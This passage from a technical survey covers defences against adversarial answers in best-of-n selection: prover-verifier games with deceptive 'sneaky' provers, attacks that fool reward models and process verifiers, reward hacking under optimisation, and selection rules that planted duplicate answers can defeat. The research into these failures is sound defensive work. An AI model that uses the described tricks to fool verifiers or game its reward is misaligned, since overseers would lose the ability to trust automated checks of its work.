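In the theorem, the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, and every problem is assumed to have at least one right and one wrong solution. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that suits its role than for any that doesn't, and among suitable solutions it must increase with the verifier's score. The proof also requires a verifier that can reach zero error, which a small model may be unable to do.

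Real training breaks several of these assumptions. Language models can represent only some functions, and their outputs are random. The reward also breaks the rule about roles, because an unsuitable solution just above the average score loses almost nothing, while a suitable one below the average loses 1. The theorem therefore gives a reason to aim for the equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

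### Stronger verifiers and subtler errors

In each round, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored as highly as the helpful prover's right ones, but this took more training in later rounds. Because the helpful and sneaky provers share one network, the delay could have come from the prover rather than from a better verifier. To check this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers against the verifier from each round. They tried the original reward, the fixed-penalty reward and a reward equal to the verifier's score.

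After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth the size of the prover. A verifier a thousandth the size of the prover remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4, the last of five rounds numbered from 0.

With the two role-based rewards, an attack counted as successful only if 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's right solutions. This standard is demanding, since a single high-scoring wrong answer can make best-of-n fail even when the average score of the wrong answers is still well below that of the right ones. The results therefore show that training an attacker became harder, but not how often the verifier would choose correctly from an adversarial pool.

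Kirchner and colleagues also tested best-of-n on pools in which half the solutions were right and half were wrong, and accuracy increased over the rounds. The wrong solutions in each round came from that round's helpful prover, so they were mistakes rather than attempts to deceive. Because both the prover and the verifier changed between rounds, some of the improvement may have come from solutions becoming easier to judge.

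The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. An early solution added 45 and 90 to get 110. A later one split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet between two people, with each $50 gallon covering 400 square feet. Its only error was calculating 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which led it to round up to four gallons instead of three and charge each person $100 instead of $75.

### Human judges and the cost in accuracy

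The game was meant to make solutions legible, meaning easy for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. They left out four judges who did no better than chance.

Judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as accurately as the original prover's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. Training only for correct answers instead made the solutions hard to follow, and OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors in judging them.

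The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. In an earlier pilot, ten people had one minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. They always saw solutions from earlier rounds first, over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. If its result is right, a stronger verifier does not necessarily protect the people who rely on it, because the errors that still fool the verifier are also harder for people to find.

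Training for legibility also limited the helpful prover's accuracy gain to about half that of a prover trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts their final accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

### Separating the answer from its explanation

Kim and Lee try to avoid this drawback by giving the two jobs to different models. They train a solver only to produce correct answers, then freeze it. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that a smaller verifier can check. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid it.

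The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Earlier prover-verifier method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. The 22.3% figure comes from Kim and Lee's own implementation of a method similar to OpenAI's, with much weaker models. They note that this prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

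Their experiment ran for two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong proofs in the second. They ran no study with human judges, so their evidence that the solutions became more legible is that they generally grew shorter and more structured.

A faithful translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, which are 43% of the total here. The verifier has to reject these, and training penalises the translator for making them convincing. The 56.9% accuracy therefore shows that translation preserves answers, but it doesn't show that the verifier can tell which ones are right.

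For answer selection, a translator could likewise rewrite every submitted candidate before it is scored. An adversary would still choose the answer but not its exact wording. It might, however, be able to influence the translator through the solution it submits.

### Finding attacks on reward models

A program can check the answer to a school maths problem, but not whether a long response is helpful. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) therefore look for deceptive responses by comparing two reward models. They train a language model, the attacker, to write responses that the target reward model scores above the usual level and the other scores very low. The attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the other model's score, and λ is usually greater than 1.

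Disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is large. In a test where a third reward model supplied the true scores, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative one on the attacker's responses (−0.70). The method cannot find a bad response that both reward models score highly.

Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks on three leading reward models had worked. Each model had a different weakness, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of long responses, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded missing punctuation.

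Bukharin and colleagues repaired reward models by adding about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better. They then retrained from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Language models could train against the new reward models for two to three times as many steps before their own quality declined. This experiment tested training rather than best-of-n selection. The repaired reward models had 8 billion parameters, and the three leading reward models were not repaired.

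### An attack that training left out

A selector that resists the adversary it trained against may have learned only to recognise that adversary. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this with several attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Their test resembles answer selection, since each of 100 prompts had one good response and three worse ones. All the reward models in the study initially ranked the good response first.

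An attacker then edited each worse response until it outscored the good one. At each step, the attacker scored 256 variants and kept the highest-scoring one, for up to 512 steps, or at most about 131,000 scores per response. The combined training included typos, shuffled words, inserted sentences, token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradients, and small shifts to the numbers that represent each token. It left out an attack in which a separate language model proposes plausible replacement words.

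| Attack | In training? | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible replacement words | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

*Failed attacks count as 512 edits.*

The plausible swaps needed more edits than before, so some protection carried over, but they still succeeded almost every time. They also don't require access to the reward model's parameters. However, the test assumes that a worse response stays worse after dozens of edits. That assumption is safe for typos but less certain for sensible replacement words, which might occasionally improve the text.

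The success rates count individual responses, but a selector fails if any of the three worse responses in a pool wins. At a success rate of 62.7%, the attacker would make the selector fail on about 95% of pools if its successes were independent, and on 62.7% if they were all concentrated in the same pools. The reward model would therefore be a poor selector even against attacks it was trained on, when the attacker has this many attempts. Tamber and colleagues allowed many attempts because weaker attacks made the models look more robust than they were.

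### Mistakes that the adversary never makes

Process verifiers, also called process reward models, can fail badly when a generator is optimised against them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained generators on competition maths problems to raise the scores from existing process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9, while fewer than 4% of the answers were right. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

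*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a process reward model against a generator that changes correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the reward model accepts the incorrect step, 0 if the reward model catches it, and −1 if the changed step is still correct. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the reward model are correct, and the rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator.

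A program labels each changed step as right or wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution. It could therefore label a correct step as wrong because the step is written in an unusual form, and the generator might learn to exploit the program instead of the reward model.

Juneja and colleagues then used the reward model to guide four language models, with up to five samples per step. The table compares its average results across the four language models with those of ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on data from tree search.

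| Benchmark | ReST-MCTS | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3% | 88.5% |
| JEEBench | 64.6% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| AIME25 | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| AMC | 53.7% | 55.3% |

The reported average gain is 3.4 points, but the average calculated from the individual benchmark accuracies is 2.3. The candidate steps came from the language models' ordinary attempts, so neither figure measures the gain on deceptive candidates.

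After training, the reward model still often accepted solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate. An outside adversary could easily write such errors, but Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely managed to during training, possibly because it had only 8 billion parameters.

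### How far robustness extends

A verifier can resist some deception without special training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers when Sonnet only argued for them, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. A low failure rate after adversarial training is therefore hard to interpret without the same verifier's rate before training.

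Sonnet did not search for arguments that would work on Haiku in either strategy, and the paper notes that its results do not cover every adaptive prover. If each attempt at a question had an independent 9% chance of fooling the verifier, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed about 91% of the time.

A stronger generator can also undo the protection. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one, so even perfect success in their game would not guarantee soundness against a more capable family. The verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe caught far fewer of a stronger generator's errors. It also rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

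Training against a stronger adversary may help. When Juneja and colleagues varied the sizes of both models, enlarging the generator improved the results more than enlarging the reward model. In the OpenAI experiments, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

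Training on deceptive candidates has so far done little harm to accuracy on ordinary ones. Tamber and colleagues' combined training changed average accuracy on ordinary preference tests from 63.3% to 62.9%. Juneja and colleagues' training lowered the score on MATH500, the benchmark closest to their training data, by nearly a point but raised scores on the other four benchmarks. Bukharin and colleagues' reward model scored slightly higher on a standard test, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%. But when they trained it on more than about 1,000 adversarial examples, the language models trained on its scores got worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the attacker's responses were not very varied.

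### Could a probe be trained this way?

None of these studies trained a correctness probe against deceptive answers. Training their verifiers and reward models could adjust many layers of a network, while a linear probe for Qwen3-14B has only 5,121 trainable parameters.

Using a linear probe limits what repeated rounds of training can achieve. Let d be the activations for a right answer minus those for a wrong answer to the same question. The probe's constant term cancels out when the two scores are compared, so a probe with weights w ranks the pair correctly if w · d is positive. Each round adds new pairs, and retraining can rank all the pairs correctly only if a single w makes w · d positive for every one.

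Suppose there are two activations, and the first two pairs have differences (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The weights (1, 1) rank both correctly. If the adversary then finds a wrong answer with the difference (−1, −1), no weights can rank all three pairs correctly, because the differences add up to zero, so their scores do too and can't all be positive. With 5,120 activations, the weights can handle many more kinds of error, but an adversary that keeps finding new ones may eventually produce a set of pairs that no weights rank correctly. The developer would then need a more complex probe or a model with different activations.

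A probe takes less compute to retrain than a language model, so using one as the verifier could allow many more rounds of the game. The training data would need the same care that Kirchner and colleagues took. If the right answers came from the ordinary generator and the wrong ones from the adversary, the probe could succeed by detecting which of the two produced each answer. Both should therefore supply right and wrong answers. The final test should use an attack method not used in training, since Tamber and colleagues' reward model looked much safer against the attacks it had trained on.

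## Selection rules that limit the damage

A developer who can't retrain a selector can still change how the system uses its scores. Best-of-n returns the single highest-scoring answer. Other rules favour answers that occur often, give less weight to very high scores, combine several selectors, or keep the preferred answer unless another candidate scores clearly higher. Researchers have mostly tested these rules on natural pools, so the results below for adversarial pools are calculations.

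### Rules that count repeated answers

Best-of-n depends partly on luck. In *Majority of the Bests*, Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that on about 175 of 500 maths questions, best-of-64 had a 10% to 90% chance of being right. On these questions, the right answer may still be the most likely output, so their rule looks for the answer that wins most often.

1. Sample N answers and score them.
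2. Draw m of these answers at random, with replacement, and record the final answer of the top scorer.
3. Repeat many times and return the final answer that won most often.

The chance of winning a draw has a simple formula. Rank the answers from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). The answer at rank k wins if all m draws have rank k or lower and at least one has rank k, which has probability

(k/N)ᵐ − ((k − 1)/N)ᵐ.

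Each draw takes m of the N samples at random with replacement, and the highest-scoring sample in the draw wins. The rule returns the final answer whose samples win the most draws. With m = 1, this is a majority vote. With m = N, the top-scoring sample appears in about 63% of the draws and wins all of them, so the rule returns the same answer as best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues set m near √N or choose it automatically.

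The table shows the percentage of right answers for Qwen2.5-3B with 128 samples and a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

| Rule | Competition maths | Chemistry | GSM8K | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 64.0 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
| Majority vote | 66.4 | 52.5 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Weighted vote | 67.5 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | 70.0 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

Rakhsha and colleagues report improvements over best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. Two of these are exact ties in their tables, which leaves 23 gains and 5 losses, with an average gain of about 3.5 points. The rule beat the weighted vote in 27 of the 30 combinations. With a newer reward model, it beat the weighted vote in only 10 of 15.

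The Majority-of-the-Bests paper proves that the distribution of winners across pools of m answers, resampled from N samples, converges to the true distribution as N grows, provided that the samples are independent and m grows more slowly than N. Even then, the rule only helps if the right answer is the most likely winner. Take a true/false question on which right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the selector adds exponentially distributed noise with mean 1. If 30% of samples are right and the pool is very large, best-of-n is right 54% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests is always right. If only 25% are right, best-of-n is right 48% of the time and Majority-of-the-Bests is never right.

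Pessimistic verification penalises rare answers directly. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, treat each distinct answer as an option whose quality is uncertain until the verifier has judged it many times. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, use this version of the rule:

value of an answer = (average score of its n copies) − α ln N/(n + 1).

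They set α to 0.5. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once loses 0.87, and one that appears ten times loses 0.16. On the AIME 2025 maths contest, with a 32-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, pessimistic verification was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a weighted vote, 66.6% for majority vote and 60.8% for best-of-n. (*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses the same name for a different method, which catches more wrong proofs but also rejects slightly more right ones.)

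### A pool with repeated wrong answers

Both rules assume that a more frequent answer is more likely to be correct. Suppose a model answers the question about *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* nine times, with wording that varies enough for the probe to give each answer a different score.

| Answer | Copies | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Astell | 1 | 0.90 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft (correct) | 3 | 0.80, 0.76, 0.72 |
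| Mary Shelley | 4 | 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.37 |
| Thomas Paine | 1 | 0.20 |

With m = 3, Mary Wollstonecraft wins 53% of the resampled pools, Mary Astell 30% and Mary Shelley 17%. Pessimistic verification gives them values of 0.49, 0.35 and 0.19. Both rules therefore choose Wollstonecraft, the correct answer, while best-of-n and majority vote do not.

Now an adversary adds reworded copies of "Mary Hays", each scoring 0.95.

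| Rule | Choice from the nine answers | Copies Mary Hays needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Mary Astell | 1 |
| Majority-of-the-Bests | Mary Wollstonecraft | 2 |
| Pessimistic verification | Mary Wollstonecraft | 2 |
| Weighted vote | Mary Wollstonecraft | 3 |
| Majority vote | Mary Shelley | 5 |

The frequency rules withstand one planted answer, but two copies of it defeat Majority-of-the-Bests and pessimistic verification. The adversary can also defeat both without introducing a new name, by adding one more copy of "Mary Astell" with a score of 0.90.

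Larger pools don't help much. In a pool of 128 with m = 11, eight top-scoring copies of a wrong answer win 51% of the draws, even if the other 120 answers are all correct. A majority vote would still select the correct answer if the pool held 63 wrong copies and the rest were correct.

Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. If every answer appears once, the top scorer has the largest share of wins in Majority-of-the-Bests, and pessimistic verification gives every answer the same penalty. Both rules and the weighted vote then choose the top-scoring answer, as best-of-n would. The same happens with proofs and essays, where two right answers rarely match.

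### Rules that trust high scores less

Soft best-of-n picks at random, giving an answer with score s a weight of e^(s/T). A temperature T near zero reproduces best-of-n, and a very high temperature gives a random pick. HedgeTune, from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, is a method for choosing T, or the pool size n, from a set of answers with known quality. Writing Q(u) for the average quality of answers at score quantile u, it picks the n that satisfies

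∫₀¹ Q(u)(1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

which is where the average quality of the selected answer stops rising. For soft best-of-n, it looks for the temperature at which higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the selected answers.

In one test, the selector's scores were accurate except for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature chose responses of about 10% higher quality than best-of-n did when the pool had about 50 or more responses.

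For some selectors, quality can have more than one turning point as n grows, contrary to a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues. Suppose the right answers are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the scores and those in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000. This example is consistent with Gui and colleagues' result that accuracy changes direction no more often than Q does. A search for the point where accuracy stops changing could settle on the minimum at 45 samples.

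*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes *InferenceTimePessimism*, which accepts or rejects sampled answers one at a time. It first sets a cut-off c so that the scores exceed c by a chosen amount β on average, counting scores below c as zero excess. If an answer's score s is above c, the method accepts it with probability (s − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score. It returns the first answer it accepts, or a fresh sample from the model if it accepts none.

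Let ε² be the selector's average squared error on the model's own answers, and p the probability that the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β and a large enough pool, the rule's expected accuracy falls short of perfect by at most a constant times √(ε²/p). This bound doesn't weaken as the pool grows further, whereas their bound for best-of-n includes a term that grows with the square root of the pool size.

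They tested the rule on several tasks with up to 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to one sample from Phi-3-Mini, using the best β for each reward model.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The rule prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Many of the differences across all tasks were not statistically significant.

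Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the amount of caution for each question. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measure how the top K scores, usually with K = √N, are spread below the maximum:

κ = average of log[(1 − s₍K+1₎)/(1 − s₍i₎)] over the top K scores,

where s₍i₎ is the i-th highest score. A large κ makes the weights nearly linear in the score (1 + s/T), and a small κ makes them nearly exponential, as in soft best-of-n. In tests on maths, multiple-choice questions and instruction-following with up to 1,024 samples, Hsu and colleagues report higher peak quality than InferenceTimePessimism, without the later decline of best-of-n. They warn that the estimate of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 samples. It also uses no correctness labels, so it can't distinguish high scores that answers deserve from high scores that they don't.

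### One planted answer and many

The guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism assumes independent samples from a known model. If the model writes a particular wrong answer once in a million samples, badly misjudging that answer adds at most a millionth to the average squared error (on a scale from 0 to 1). This is negligible when all candidates are sampled from the model, but the misjudgment can matter if someone puts the answer directly into the pool.

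Random choice still offers some protection against a single planted answer. Suppose InferenceTimePessimism goes through 100 candidates in random order, accepts each of 99 ordinary ones with probability 0.1, and always accepts one planted answer with the maximum score. It returns the planted answer about 10% of the time, whereas best-of-n would always return it. With ten planted answers among the 100, it returns one of them 54% of the time. The same randomness also works against a rare right answer, which would be returned only about 10% of the time even if it had the maximum score and no candidates were planted.

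Another weakness of Best-of-Tails is that an adversary can influence how cautiously it selects. In a pool of 100, if eleven answers tie for the top score, κ is zero and the weights become fully exponential. Suppose the eleven score 0.95, the other 89 score 0.5 and T is 0.1. Best-of-Tails then selects one of the eleven 92% of the time, compared with 18% if the weights were linear.

HedgeTune fits its settings to answers from a particular source, so a temperature tuned on natural pools may be much too low for adversarial ones. Tuning on labelled adversarial pools could show that the scores are worthless there. HedgeTune would then pick at random, which is usually worse than greedy decoding if most of the pool is wrong.

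### Several selectors at once

An ensemble scores each answer with several selectors and uses their average, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This helps if the selectors make different mistakes. In the normal-score example, one selector with an AUC of 0.86 picks the right answer over the best of 100 wrong drafts 18% of the time. Averaging four such selectors raises this to 67% if their errors are independent, but only to 29% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more selectors can't raise it above about 36%.

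These figures assume that the adversary can see the combined score. An adversary who sees only one selector's scores does worse. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one leading reward model rarely worked on another. But a third of the wrong answers in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* fooled most of the language-model judges. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

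If the linear probes in an ensemble all read the same activations, averaging their raw scores gives another linear probe, with the average of their weights. This probe may be more accurate, but an adversary can attack it exactly like a single probe. Taking the lowest score avoids this, since a wrong answer then has to score well on every probe to be selected.

### Keeping the preferred answer by default

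A fallback rule keeps the preferred answer unless the top-scoring candidate beats it by more than a margin τ. A margin of zero gives best-of-n with the preferred answer included in the pool, and an infinite margin gives greedy decoding.

For any selector, the selection advantage is (1 − g)f − gh, where g is the accuracy of the preferred answers, f is the share of wrong preferred answers that the rule fixes, and h is the share of right ones that it spoils. Raising the margin τ lowers both f and h, and it helps as long as the switches it prevents would have spoiled more answers than they fixed. On a set of labelled questions, the best margin is therefore at least as accurate as both best-of-n and greedy decoding.

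To show how much the margin reduces the selection advantage, the table gives that advantage in percentage points for the normal-score example, with g at 60% and the margin measured in standard deviations. Each pool holds the preferred answer and one alternative, and exactly one of them is right. An adversary can add the best of 100 wrong drafts.

| Margin | No attack | Best of 100 drafts added |
|---|---|---|
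| 0 | +26 | −42 |
| 1 | +23 | −23 |
| 2 | +14 | −5 |
| 3 | +6 | +1 |

A margin of 1 gives up little without an attack and roughly halves the loss with one. Avoiding a loss requires a margin of about 3, which gives up more than three-quarters of the ordinary gain. With 1,000 drafts, there is still a loss of about 6 points with that margin, and heavier-tailed scores could make the loss larger.

A score with a fixed maximum gives a firmer guarantee. If scores run from 0 to 1, no candidate can replace a preferred answer that scores at least 1 − τ, however many drafts the adversary tries. The adversary can therefore lower accuracy by at most the share of questions whose preferred answer is right and scores below 1 − τ. Suppose 60 of 100 preferred answers are right and 45 of those score at least 0.7. With a margin of τ = 0.3, the adversary can lower accuracy by at most 15 percentage points, compared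 with up to 60 under best-of-n.

However, the rule can't correct a wrong preferred answer that scores at least 1 − τ. Xi and colleagues' probe scored wrong answers that the model chose consistently 0.67 on average, so a large margin would leave many of these errors uncorrected. It would also block some good corrections. In Gekhman and colleagues' example, the probe scored the correct answer, Volvo Buses, 0.465 and BMW 0.024, so a margin of 0.45 would keep BMW.

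Nobody appears to have tested this rule with a learned selector on adversarial pools. A test of best-of-n could easily include it, since the same scores give the result for every margin. The preferred answer must come from a model that the adversary can't influence.

### Controlling where candidates come from

If a system draws every candidate itself, nobody can add copies or submit the best of a thousand private drafts. This restores the assumption of independent samples, but the guarantees also require the selector to be accurate on that generator's answers. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover gave independent samples, but the selector was not accurate on them. Independent samples from an honest generator can have the same problem if text in the prompt, such as a retrieved web page, steers the generator towards a particular wrong answer.

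A system that needs outside candidates can stop them from adding votes by counting only its own model's samples. An outside answer would then get one vote each time the model produces it, and an adversary who submitted 50 copies of "Mary Hays" would not add a vote.

But the voting rule gives up the main benefit of outside candidates, which is supplying answers the model rarely produces. For 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the probe ranked the true answer first even though the model did not produce it in 1,000 samples. The voting rule would reject all of these answers. Limiting each outside source to one candidate is less restrictive, but an adversary can pretend to be several sources, and one high-scoring wrong answer is enough to defeat best-of-n.

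### Replacing the score with a check

An exact checker, which accepts only right answers, removes the problem that these rules only reduce. The system can return any answer that passes, regardless of the size of the pool or the source of the candidates. A learned selector can still choose among the accepted answers, for example to find the shortest program.

Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones, are not exact in this sense, because a program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. An adversary who knows the tests can write a program that handles only those cases. One who doesn't know them can still submit many programs. If each wrong program has a 1 in 200 chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 500 independent wrong programs passes is about 92%. Fresh, hidden tests make it harder for a wrong program to pass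 but can't rule it out.

The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its logical rules. An accepted proof covers every case, but only of the exact statement it proves. If the adversary also writes the formal version of the question, it can choose an easier statement and prove that. The developer therefore has to fix the statement in advance and reject proofs that add their own axioms or leave gaps. Lean can't check the answer to a question like who wrote a book, and a right answer without a formal proof fails the check, so coverage falls. If no candidate passes, the system can keep the preferred answer.

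Some tasks allow checks on parts of an answer. In *Best-of-Evidence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) break candidate answers about medical images into claims and record which candidates assert or deny each one. The system spends a limited budget on checks that could change its choice, and each result raises or lowers the score of every candidate it bears on. In the ideal case, checking six yes-or-no claims is enough to identify the correct answer among 64 candidates, while testing whole candidates one by one takes 60 checks to find it 95% of the time.

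This method takes the pool as given and doesn't require independent candidates, so it suits outside submissions better than InferenceTimePessimism does. However, its starting scores depend on how often each answer occurs, so an adversary can still raise an answer's starting score by submitting duplicates. In the experiments, a larger language model did the checks, and an adversary could search for false claims that this model accepts. Even perfect checks would not have found a right answer for between 18% and 39% of the questions in the four test sets, because none of the 16 candidates was right.
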